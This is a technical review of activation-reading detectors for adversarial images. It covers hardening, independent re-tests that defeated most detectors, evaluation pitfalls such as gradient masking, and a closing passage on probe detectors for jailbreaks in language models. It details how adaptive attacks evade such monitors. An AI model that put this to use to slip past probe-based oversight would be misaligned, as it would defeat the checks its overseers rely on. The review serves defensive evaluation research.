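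Rounds and colleagues trained a detector on several attack algorithms at once and report higher detection rates than those of several alternatives. One of the attacks was a modified DeepFool. The original stops at the boundary between two classes, and the *Supplementary Information* (2020) adds a constant that pushes the image a chosen distance past it. This is sensible because the traces an attack leaves in deep layers depend on how far it goes past the boundary. But training on attacks against the classifier, however varied, does not prepare a detector for an attacker who follows the detector's own gradient. Metzen and colleagues' ordinary detector reliably detected the attack it was trained on, but did no better than chance against such an attacker when σ was 0.3.

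*Adversarially-robust probes for Deep Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses probes on the layers of an ordinary network to classify images rather than to detect attacks. The probes' parameters follow directly from the training data, attacked versions of it, or both. In the paper's experiments, the probes were significantly more robust than the network itself, even to attacks aimed at the probes. A defender could turn a probe into a detector by flagging any image on which the probe and the network disagree, much as Vashagh and Razavi-Far do with their verifier. An attacker would then have to make both give the same wrong label.

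### What the methods cost, and how far their tests reach

Four of these methods train against attacks on the detector itself and report enough detail for a comparison:

| Method | What it reads | What it trains, and what stays frozen | Cost on clean images | Attack steps in training | Tests beyond the training attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | Activations at one layer | A small attached network; classifier frozen | Included in an accuracy just above 70% | A short attack for each batch | None for the hardened detector |
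| Lapid and colleagues | The image | A separate detector; classifier frozen | 5% of clean images flagged | 100 | Plain PGD, selective attacks, other budgets and classifiers |
| Yin and colleagues | The image | One detector per class; classifier not needed in training | Depends on the threshold | 40, for each of ten detectors | Longer attacks, larger budgets and other norms |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | The image | A copy of the classifier; original frozen | About 5% of clean images flagged | 7 | Two other L∞ attacks and an L2 attack |

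RADAR leaves the classifier and its labels unchanged, but a system that rejects 5% of clean images still loses 5% of its useful output. There is therefore some trade-off between clean and robust performance, although Lapid and colleagues write that leaving the classifier alone avoids one. Bunzel found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers lose an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy, so the detector's advantage is small. Yin and colleagues could match an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy by accepting more images, but this led to many more errors under attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is less accurate than the classifier it was copied from, at 85.7% compared with 93.4% on the same clean CIFAR-10 images. The labels are no less accurate, because they still come from the original classifier, but clean and attacked images become harder to separate.

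The attack takes the most computation. With 100 orthogonal steps, each needing a gradient from both the classifier and the detector, RADAR runs about 200 forward and backward passes for every update of the detector's weights. Lapid and colleagues say this takes substantially more computation than ordinary adversarial training, so they used 50 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. Yin and colleagues call computation a major drawback of their method and suggest that the ten detectors could share some of it. An attached detector like Metzen and colleagues' needs less computation because it is small and reuses activations that the classifier computes anyway.

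The reported robustness varies far more than these design differences would suggest. On CIFAR-10, with about 5% of clean images flagged, attackers got past Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier 57% of the time at 8/255, but got past RADAR's ResNet-18 detector only 5% of the time at twice that budget. Both detectors are hardened networks of the same type that take the image as input. RADAR's longer training attacks could explain some of the gap. But RADAR's results improve when the attacker has a larger budget, while the verifier's are nearly identical under three different L∞ attacks, so the 57% is probably more trustworthy. RADAR's detectors may have learned to recognise the pattern left by one optimiser with large steps, in which case a more careful attack would evade them. Tramèr argues that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, and attacks on even the best robust classifiers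 succeed far more often than this, so RADAR's near-zero attack success rate is also suspicious.

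## Have these detectors survived stronger attacks?

The team that proposes a detector usually also picks the attacks that test it, and has little reason to keep looking for a successful attack once one fails. Between 2017 and 2021, other researchers published four papers that re-tested about twenty detectors. Their attacks evaded every detector, and most of the detectors lost nearly all of the protection their designers had claimed. Nicholas Carlini co-authored all four papers, so they aren't fully independent. But when the team behind the 2020 paper sent its results to the designers of the thirteen defences it had attacked, all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

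### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, rebuilding the seven detectors that had no public code. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors could evade all ten. Six also did much worse than expected against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade a detector.

One of the ten was Metzen and colleagues' attached detector, which reads an inner convolutional layer. Carlini and Wagner's rebuilt version caught 99% of simple attacks such as the one-step attack, in line with the original results. Against their own stronger attack, still aimed only at the classifier, the best detector they could train caught 81% of the attacked images and flagged 28% of the clean ones. Their set-up may explain part of the drop. They found this detector very difficult to train, and they attached it after the first residual block, whereas Metzen and colleagues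 found that a deeper position worked best against DeepFool, another attack that looks for small perturbations.

An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the detector could fool both with an average L2 perturbation of 0.227, 34% more than the 0.169 needed to fool the classifier alone. The attacked images still looked the same as the originals.

To test transfer, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained a detector on each half. The attacker knew the classifier and one of the detectors, and tried to get past the other. Low-confidence adversarial images succeeded 84% of the time, and high-confidence ones, with perturbations 28% larger, succeeded 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner label these figures as MNIST results, but this may be a slip, because they also note that the detector was claimed to be robust only on CIFAR-10.

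Carlini and Wagner almost certainly tested the ordinary detector, not the hardened one. They write that they trained it the same way as another detector in their survey, which learns from a fixed set of attacked images, and they never mention generating new attacks against the detector during training. Their result therefore agrees with Metzen and colleagues' earlier finding that the ordinary detector fails against an adaptive attack, but it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that the hardened detector stays above 70% accuracy at a budget of 1/255. The two tests used perturbations of similar size, since a change of 1/255 to every colour value has an L2 length of about 0.217.

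Another of the ten detectors, by Xin Li and Fuxin Li, attaches a linear classifier to each convolutional layer and accepts an image only if every classifier does. In the original tests on ImageNet, the first classifier alone caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 40% of clean images. False alarms accumulated across layers, and the full chain flagged 98% of clean images. Eight classifiers that each wrongly flagged 40% independently would produce that figure.

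A third detector estimates how common an image's activations at the last hidden layer are among clean images with the same label. The detector failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of attacked images looked more typical of the wrong class than their originals did of the right class. It did better on MNIST, where it raised the average L2 perturbation that an attacker with full knowledge needed from 2.05 to 3.81, and people could begin to notice the changes.

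The detector that held up best runs the network repeatedly with different units switched off at random and flags an image if the outputs vary too much, rather than if the activations look unusual. The attacker still evaded it 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 the average perturbation rose about fivefold, to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner consider it the only one of the ten detectors that they didn't completely break, though the changes to the images were still invisible.

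### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on their classifier based on dimension estimates, and it never succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this should have been a warning sign, because the attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation. They traced the failure to changes in which images were the nearest neighbours. The dimension estimate depends on the distances from an image to its nearest clean neighbours, and the attack's gradient shows how to change the distances to the current ones. As the image moves, other images become its nearest neighbours, so the gradient keeps pointing the wrong way.

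Athalye and colleagues didn't need an adaptive attack. They used an oblivious one that pushed images well past the class boundary, so that the network was highly confident in the wrong label. With a budget of 0.015, about half the usual one, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the attacked images and 98% of clean ones, so it was barely better than flagging images at random. (The paper's summary table gives 5% accuracy at the larger budget of 0.031. That can't be the lowest possible figure, since an attacker with the larger budget can use the same images.)

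Ma and colleagues said they had never intended the method as a defence. The result still undermines the method as a description of adversarial inputs. High dimension estimates may occur only with certain attacks, such as those that stop close to the decision boundary, rather than with adversarial images in general.

### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, most researchers accepted that a defence needs an adaptive test. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these tests were any good, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and their two co-authors chose thirteen defences, including five that detect or reject suspicious inputs, from leading conferences and found attacks that got past all thirteen.

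One of the five uses a network's raw class scores, the activations just before softmax, and flags an image if random noise changes them in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images, fewer than it flags among clean ones. The detector could catch the attacks in the original test because they left images either unusually close to a class boundary or unusually far past it. The new attack pushed each image's class scores toward those of a real image from another class, so the attacked images were about as far from the boundary as clean images usually are.

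A second system classifies CIFAR-10 images using activations from an intermediate layer of a VGG network, and rejects images whose class probabilities look abnormal. The four researchers altered each image so that its activations at that layer matched those of a clean image from another class, as Sabour and colleagues had done in 2016. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, every attacked image was misclassified and none was rejected. If the activations at that layer match closely enough, everything the system computes from them will also look normal.

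The third re-test is the most relevant to hardening, because Yin and colleagues had trained their per-class detectors on attacks against those same detectors. The four researchers expected this defence to hold, and wrote that Yin and colleagues "seemed to have done everything right". At 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, they reduced the robust accuracy of the classifier with its detectors from 30% to 11%, and that of the detector-only version from 55% to 37%. The latter is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Doubling the attack steps to 200 and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so these figures are probably close to the true robust accuracy.

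Yin and colleagues' detectors therefore kept between a third and two thirds of the robustness their designers had reported. This is probably the best available guide to how Metzen and colleagues' hardened detector would do against stronger attacks, but it is imperfect because Yin and colleagues' detectors take the image as input and were trained much more thoroughly.

### Dense-Layer Analysis and three others

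In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues used their selective and orthogonal attacks to re-test four detectors, two of which read activations. Dense-Layer Analysis, by Philip Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network to distinguish clean images from attacked ones using activations from the classifier's dense layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the classifier during training, in the hope that an attacker's optimiser will find and exploit them. It flags an image if the activations the image produces resemble the pattern that a planted weakness produces.

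The other two were a detector that compares the outputs of two related classifiers and one that looks for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels. The pixel detector ran on ImageNet and the rest on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of attacks that went unflagged and made the classifier output a chosen wrong label. Bryniarski and colleagues tried only the orthogonal attack on the pixel detector, because it is slow to run. Each of the other rows uses the better of the two attack methods.

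| Detector | Attack success in the original paper | Re-test, ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | Re-test, ε = 0.01, 50% false positives | Re-test, ε = 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 92% |
| Dense-Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 87% |
| Two classifiers compared | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 98% |
| Pixel relations | 3% | 99% | 54% | 62% |

At the usual budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 5% false positive rate, attacks succeeded on every image against all four detectors. Even a 50% false positive rate would stop only a minority of attacks at that budget. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any wrong label.

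At the smaller budget, Dense-Layer Analysis did best of the four. At a 5% false positive rate, the orthogonal attack got past it 37% of the time and the selective attack 83% of the time. A researcher who ran only the orthogonal attack would have concluded that the detector stopped most attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method to new defences without adapting it.

The results for Dense-Layer Analysis and the honeypot defence are especially reliable because the designers of both systems confirmed that the attacked images evaded detection. The pixel result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network, which is easier to attack using gradients.

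### Common errors, and how to spot them

The original tests missed these attacks for a few reasons. Most of these reasons leave signs in the published results, so a reader can often spot them without running code.

The simplest testing error is to use weak attacks, which made Metzen and colleagues' detector look nearly perfect. Adding more attacks doesn't help if they are all alike. One of the thirteen defences had been tested against three iterated attacks so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. Testers should include attacks that work in different ways and vary how far they push inputs past the class boundary, since changing that distance alone defeated the dimension estimates.

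An attack described as adaptive can also be weak. An adaptive attack should normally do much better than an oblivious one, and if the two give similar results, the adaptive attack probably isn't making good use of information about the defence. One defence, which averages a classifier's outputs over mixtures of images, had a reported accuracy of 63% under an oblivious attack and about 57% under an adaptive one. A re-evaluation that included the mixing step in the attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same classifier without the defence.

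Another common error is to optimise a surrogate, a quantity related to what the deployed system computes that doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds. Yin and colleagues' attack on the classifier with its detectors raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was most favourable. The system uses only the detector for the class that the classifier outputs, so the attack could use its budget on the wrong detector. In the version without a classifier, the attack could raise every detector's score equally and leave the label unchanged. Testers can check for this error by asking whether perfectly optimising the objective would always defeat the real system. If it might not, they should change the objective before drawing conclusions about the detector.

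An attack's objective can seem reasonable but be hard to optimise. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the detector that switches units off at random used a single objective combining the classifier and the detector. The detector still caught 60% of the attacked images, and if they had stopped there, they might have reported that it was fairly robust. They then changed the objective to producing the same wrong label from many randomly altered copies of the network, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

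A defence can appear robust mostly because the attack used too few optimisation steps. One of the thirteen defences, an ensemble of classifiers, had a reported accuracy of 48% at a budget of 0.01 under a ten-step attack. Tripling the step size reduced it to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Repeating the attack from three random starting points reduced it to 7%, and a different type of attack eventually reduced it to zero. A paper should therefore show that adding steps and starting points no longer changes the result. Even then, the attack may have missed some adversarial examples, as it did here.

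Gradient masking is harder to rule out, because the attack may run for long enough and still follow useless gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of it:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't succeed every time.
- Random search within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
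- A much larger budget doesn't produce a much higher success rate.

The third sign appeared in the original evaluation of a speech recognition detector, one of the five in the 2020 paper. The detector transcribes the start of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full recording's transcript. Its designers reported that attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on how much they could change the recording, although such attacks can replace the recording with anything. The attack in the re-evaluation succeeded every time, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 values, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

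Some detectors appear to work only because of a bug or a quirk of the data. The code for one detector left out a standard step of PGD, so two versions of the attack that usually perform almost equally well succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. Researchers re-evaluating the detector noticed this gap in the paper's results before they found the cause in the code. Carlini and Wagner found that a pixel-based detector worked well on MNIST because the border pixels there are almost always exactly 0, and attacks had made them slightly positive. On CIFAR-10 there was no such difference, and the detector failed.

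### Does it help to keep the detector secret?

Defenders can reply that few real attackers have the detector's weights. *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (Sperl, 2023) treats gray-box attacks, in which the attacker knows only part of the system, as the main threat to Dense-Layer Analysis, and tests full-knowledge attacks separately. This is a fair reply to Bryniarski and colleagues, who tested only attackers with full knowledge. Their results don't show how often attackers would get past a copy of Dense-Layer Analysis they had never seen.

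Other re-evaluations suggest that keeping a detector secret gives limited protection. The attack on the dimension-based classifier used no knowledge of the detector. The transfer attack on Metzen and colleagues' detector succeeded 84% to 98% of the time without access to the detector's weights. To test the detector that compares activations at the last hidden layer, Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the MNIST training images and the attacker the remaining 5%. The attacker built a substitute detector from that 5%, and the attack worked as well as it did with full knowledge, with no increase in perturbation.

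These transfer tests were quite favourable to the attacker, however. In the test of Metzen and colleagues' detector, the attacker had an exact copy of the classifier and had to guess only the detector, which the defender had trained in a known way on similar data. There was also no fixed limit on the perturbation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* estimates that transfer attacks in general do much worse, with even the best typically succeeding less than half of the time. That estimate is for attacks prepared on a separately trained substitute for the whole network, and the paper adds that success depends strongly on how close the substitute is to the target. Keeping the detector secret therefore probably helps much less if anyone can download the classifier.

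An attacker who can submit images and see the results may not need a substitute model. According to the same paper, attacks that use only the system's final decision can do as well as gradient-based ones if they run for long enough. They usually need many queries, which an operator could limit or watch for, but the protection would then come from those measures rather than the detector. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker make queries and know the architecture and training method, though the defender may keep the weights hidden.

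They also reject an attacker's computing time as a measure of protection, writing that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Sperl measures something similar for a later detector that uses gradients, plotting how many optimisation steps an adaptive attacker needs to succeed at least 80% of the time. Extra steps may deter an attacker who needs millions of adversarial images, but they make little difference if a single image is enough.

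### Detectors from 2024 onwards

The adaptive results for Layer Regression, A Few Large Shifts, U-CAN, RADAR and Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier all come from the teams that proposed them. In 2020, the adaptive results for Dense-Layer Analysis also came from its designers, who reported that attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time. Larger budgets don't help the attacker against Layer Regression or RADAR, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of gradient masking. The joint attack on A Few Large Shifts was probably not optimising well either.

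Researchers with competing detectors have tested some of these. Yun and colleagues got past BEYOND on most images at 8/255, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far got past a simplified Mahalanobis detector every time. Rivals have a reason to attack other people's detectors harder than their own, but a successful attack counts no matter who finds it. The detectors that rivals failed to break, or that nobody else attacked, are harder to judge. The earlier re-tests give only a rough idea of how far their figures might fall, because the drops differed widely. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37% for Yin and colleagues' detectors, while the share of attacks that Dense-Layer Analysis stopped at the smaller budget fell from at least 87% to 17%.

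## Does reading more layers make evasion harder?

Several of the detectors that failed these re-tests read only one layer, so an obvious remedy is to read more. The attacker would then need one small perturbation that passes the detector's check at every layer, and each added layer should make such perturbations rarer. Dense-Layer Analysis reads several layers, and attackers still evaded it every time at the usual perturbation budget, but one failure doesn't settle the general question. A simple geometric argument shows when adding layers does make evasion harder.

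### A linear model

The model below is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that close to a given image, the classifier's score and the probes' readings all change linearly with the colour values. Let w be the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest, with the score scaled so that w has length 1, and let m be how far the score must move before the label changes. Each of the k probes has an input gradient gᵢ, which gives the change in its reading for a small change in each colour value. The attacker wants the shortest perturbation δ that changes the label and leaves every reading where it was:

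w·δ = m,  and gᵢ·δ = 0 for every i

Let Pw be the projection of w onto the span of the probes' gradients, meaning the part of w that some combination of those gradients can reproduce. The remainder, w − Pw, is perpendicular to all of them. Since δ must also be perpendicular to all of them, Pw contributes nothing to w·δ, and therefore

m = (w − Pw)·δ ≤ ‖w − Pw‖ · ‖δ‖

Write R² for the squared length of Pw. Because w has length 1, Pythagoras gives ‖w − Pw‖ = √(1 − R²), so

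‖δ‖ ≥ m / √(1 − R²)

The perturbation δ = m(w − Pw)/(1 − R²) has this length, so it is the smallest that works. Without probes, the attacker would need a perturbation of length m.

R² lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the probes' gradients overlap with the attack direction w. An R² of 0.75 doubles the perturbation the attacker needs, and a single probe can achieve that if its gradient lies 30 degrees from w. Ten probes with random gradients raise the required perturbation by only about 0.16%, because in 3,072 dimensions they cover on average 10/3,072 of w's squared length. Doubling the perturbation would take roughly 2,300 random probes. Overlap with the attack direction therefore matters much more than the number of layers, and an extra probe helps only if it covers part of w that the other probes miss.

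For one probe, the best perturbation points in the same direction as Bryniarski and colleagues' orthogonal step. Carlini and Wagner's attack on Metzen and colleagues' detector gives a rough idea of realistic R² values. Fooling both the detector and the classifier took a perturbation 34% longer than fooling the classifier alone, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.45 in this model. A detector attached at one layer therefore lengthened the required perturbation as much as about 1,400 random probes would.

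### What the model leaves out

Real attackers only have to keep the readings below a threshold, not fixed. Suppose the gradient of the probe at 30 degrees is also scaled to length 1. If the threshold lets that probe's reading move by half of m, the attacker needs a perturbation only 24% longer than without the probe, compared with twice as long if the reading had to stay fixed. Attackers can also target whichever wrong class needs the shortest perturbation, since each has its own w and m.

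The gradients of a real network change as the image changes. This may open a curved path around the probes, or it may lead the attacker's optimiser astray. The formula also uses Euclidean length. For an L∞ budget, the smallest ε is

m / min over c of ‖w − Σ cᵢgᵢ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The answer still depends on how well the probes' gradients can reproduce w, but the numbers differ.

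The most important omission concerns detectors that look for disagreement between layers. In the earlier example of the attacked cat, leaving the shallow reading unchanged is precisely what gives the attack away, so the attacker has to move it towards the dogs. Suppose k probes have gradients of length 1, perpendicular to w and to each other, and the attacker must move each reading by t. The required length is then

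√(m² + k·t²)

If t equals m, three such probes double the perturbation, and ten probes more than triple it. Here the number of layers matters, and a lack of overlap helps the defender. Whether more layers make evasion harder therefore depends on what the detector checks and whether the layers' gradients are independent.

### Attacks that fool one layer at a time

The main test of this on a real network used a classifier rather than a detector. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) adapted an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-152 to CIFAR-10 and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the image's class. They then attacked the network's final output with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Most probes still predicted the correct class, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only at the last few layers.

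They also attacked individual probes at five depths. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, but layers far from it were mostly unaffected. The layers seemed to form three groups (early, middle and late), and an attack on one group rarely fooled the other two. The workshop paper *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* stresses that this holds for layers after the attacked one as well as those before it.

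That is surprising, since a late layer receives only what the earlier layers pass on. A likely explanation is that an early layer of this network outputs hundreds of thousands of numbers, and a probe's mistake can depend on a combination of them that later layers barely use. An attack can then make the probe wrong while leaving most of the useful information intact.

In the linear model, poor transfer suggests that the gradients at different depths overlap little. This makes an attack on the final output harder to detect by checking whether shallow readings have changed, because the attack hardly changes them. Low overlap is more useful to a detector or classifier that requires the layers to agree, since the attacker must then shift each group of layers separately. The gain may still be small. If all 54 layers were independent and each needed the same shift, the attacker's perturbation would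 have to be √54, or about 7.3, times as long as for one layer. With three independent groups, the factor is √3, or about 1.7.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan mention that disagreement between layers could be used to detect tampered images, but they pursued the harder goal of recovering the correct label.

### The combining rule and the claimed robustness

Their classifier, which they call a self-ensemble, treats each layer's probe as a voter. Averaging the probes' class scores would be risky, because an attacker could push one layer to an extreme score and outweigh the rest. The rule they use instead, CrossMax, has three steps:

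1. For each layer, subtract its highest class score from all its scores, so that its favourite class gets 0 and the others get negative values.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or the k-th highest value, and choose the class with the largest result.

Here is an invented example with two classes and three layers, of which the attacker has fooled only the deep one:

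| Layer | Raw scores (cat, dog) | After step 1 (cat, dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 4, 1 | 0, −3 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Deep | 0, 20 | −20, 0 |

The raw scores average 2.3 for "cat" and 7.3 for "dog", so averaging gives the wrong label, "dog". Step 2 changes nothing here because each class's highest value is already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax gives the correct label, "cat".

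The order of the first two steps, both subtractions, strongly affects robust accuracy. In a test on ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks at 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with the full rule, 4% without the subtractions, and 0% with their order reversed. To combine layers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the third-highest value instead of the median because shallow layers are less accurate than deep ones.

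The classifier has another component that has nothing to do with reading layers. It receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random shifts, noise and small colour changes. The reported robust accuracies at 8/255, without adversarial training, show how much each part contributed:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions, final output only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
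| Same, with layers combined | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three snapshots from one training run, final outputs combined | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| Three networks, each with layers combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |

The best adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard then scored 73.7% and 42.7%, so these claims were remarkable. But even if the claimed figures are right, they give mixed support for reading intermediate layers. Combining the layers of one network helped a lot on CIFAR-100, but combining only the final outputs of three snapshots did slightly better. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance.

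The attack was a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised classifiers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan list accuracy after each stage of the attack. For their best CIFAR-100 classifier, accuracy fell as low as 37.3%, below the leaderboard's best. The higher headline figure seems to come from running the finished attack images through the classifier again with new random noise.

### The re-evaluation and its own error

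In November 2024, Jie Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that an adaptive attack reduced the classifier's robust accuracy to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains why this result was partly wrong. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total perturbation therefore reached about 31/255 after four rounds and could grow to 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December.

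With the bug fixed, the attack still removes most of the claimed robustness. The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* reports that robustness fell from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, both at 8/255. It attributes the original results to gradient masking caused by the classifier's randomness and by CrossMax.

The combining rule as written can cause this. As long as at least three layers rank "cat" first, the third-highest value for "cat" is exactly 0, and small changes to the image don't alter it. Its gradient is therefore zero, which gives an ordinary attack no information about how to lower it. The value for "dog" does have a gradient, but it comes from whichever layer currently has the third-highest value, and that layer may change as the image changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this switching as an advantage because the attacker's target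 keeps changing. Changes in which points were nearest neighbours had misled attacks on local intrinsic dimensionality in much the same way.

Fort replied that the first re-evaluation had attacked a quick demonstration model. When he tested a model using all 54 layers against correctly bounded adaptive attacks, preliminary robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was above 20%. This doesn't conflict with the corrected 14%, because the models differ and a stronger attack might lower either figure. Both figures are far below 48% and below what adversarial training achieves. They are above an ordinary network's 0%, but the noise and multiple resolutions may contribute as much to this improvement as the layers do.

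He also argues that some successful attacks aren't really mistakes. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and people tended to choose the same wrong class as the model ("road" for a house, "mountain" for a sea). Two selected images and a restricted choice of classes are weak evidence for a general claim. The effect also can't explain most of the drop in accuracy, since adversarially trained classifiers still label about 43% of CIFAR-100 images correctly under strong attacks at the same budget.

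In the original paper, when attackers were allowed large perturbations, the changes looked like the target class to a human (a pear became two apples). Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that models with such interpretable attacks will also be robust. The re-evaluation provides a counterexample, at least for small perturbations.

Jabary's master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (2025), tested the self-ensemble on CIFAR-10 and found that combining layers consistently beat using the last layer alone in the harder tests. But he concludes that robustness still can't be achieved without adversarial training. AutoAttack has also overestimated the robustness of randomised ensembles in other work. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes one with an adversarially trained base that had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive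 attack. Philippon and Gagné write in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

These percentages are not detection rates. An attack can make the self-ensemble output "dog" while many of its layers still favour "cat", and a detector that flags disagreement might catch that image. But the gap between the two kinds of attack does carry over to detectors. Intermediate layers that resist an attack on the final output may be much easier to fool when the attacker also targets them, and a rule that combines many layers can hide this weakness by making the joint attack hard to optimise.

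### Attackers can read the layers too

Intermediate activations also help attackers, even when the defence doesn't use them. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) freezes a defended network's weights and trains a small classifier on the activations of each block. The attack then follows a weighted mixture of two gradients, one from the network's output and one from an added classifier, usually the one at the second-to-last block. Once that classifier is wrong, the attack concentrates on the output.

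LAFEAT, an attack that uses intermediate layers, reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 20 published CIFAR-10 defences tested, most of which rely on some form of adversarial training. Its maximum computation per image was also somewhat lower. The difference in accuracy was only 0.06 to 0.16 percentage points for the strongest defences, those that kept more than 50% accuracy, but reached 2.3 points for one of the weaker ones. Not all of the gain comes from reading layers, because LAFEAT also uses a new error measure and a schedule of shrinking steps, but adding the intermediate classifier made the largest difference in the paper's comparison of components.

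Some of Yu and colleagues' evidence seems to contradict Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that attacks transfer poorly between layers. On seven supposedly robust networks, Yu and colleagues attacked only an added classifier at an early block, and the resulting images often fooled the final output. The two studies used different networks and different probes. Yu and colleagues average each feature over all positions in the image before classification, whereas Fort and Lakshminarayanan give their probes every position separately. Averaged features are probably closer to what the later layers use, so attacks on them should transfer better to those layers. If so, how independent the layers look depends partly on the probes used.

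Defenders can try to harden the intermediate layers. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found that networks that withstand perturbations of the image are easily fooled by small perturbations applied directly to the activations. They fine-tuned the networks to resist both. Yu and colleagues added classifiers at the intermediate blocks to ordinary adversarial training, which raised clean accuracy by about four points but raised accuracy under their own attack only from 41.05% to 41.26%.

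### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To test whether reading more layers helps, a researcher would compare a single-layer and a multi-layer detector on the same classifier and images, with the same definition of a successful attack. The single-layer detector should read the best layer, chosen in advance on separate data. Otherwise the multi-layer detector may do better just because it includes a better layer.

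Detectors that read different numbers of layers must be compared at the same overall false positive rate, not the same rate per layer, because false alarms accumulate across layers. If a detector flags an image whenever any of its eight layers does, and each layer independently flags 1% of clean images, the detector flags 7.7% of them.

The detectors also need similar capacity and training. Eight probes on eight layers have more weights than one probe on one layer, so a better baseline would be eight different probes on the same layer. If that baseline does equally well, the benefit comes from the number of probes, not from reading several layers. Either both detectors or neither should be adversarially trained, and if both are, they should be trained with the same number of attack steps. Studies that compare early-layer with mid-layer probes in language models need the same controls.

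Each detector then needs its own adaptive attack. Giving both attacks the same number of steps would favour the multi-layer detector, because its joint objective is harder to optimise. The researcher should run each attack until it stops improving, average over any randomness, and replace rules such as "third highest" with smooth approximations when computing gradients. Attacking subsets of the scores may also help, since dropping one score from the objective made the attack on A Few Large Shifts stronger. Finally, the researcher should compare every attacked image with its original, which would have revealed the accumulating perturbations in the first re-evaluation of the self-ensemble.

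The most informative result would be the size of the smallest perturbation that evades each detector on each image, reported with R² computed from the real gradients. For detectors that check whether readings have changed, the linear model predicts that this size will increase with R² but, for a given R², will hardly increase with the number of layers. For detectors that require agreement, it should increase with the number of independent groups of layers.

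## Do the same methods protect language models?

Defenders can attach the same kinds of probe to a language model's layers, and by 2026 several groups had done so to catch jailbreaks. The results from image classifiers carry over only partly, because the attacker faces different constraints and the detector has a different task.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates every token's list, partly using information from earlier tokens. The designer of a detector therefore has to choose which tokens to use as well as which layers. Many detectors use only the activations at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the next word from them and they can contain information from all the earlier tokens.

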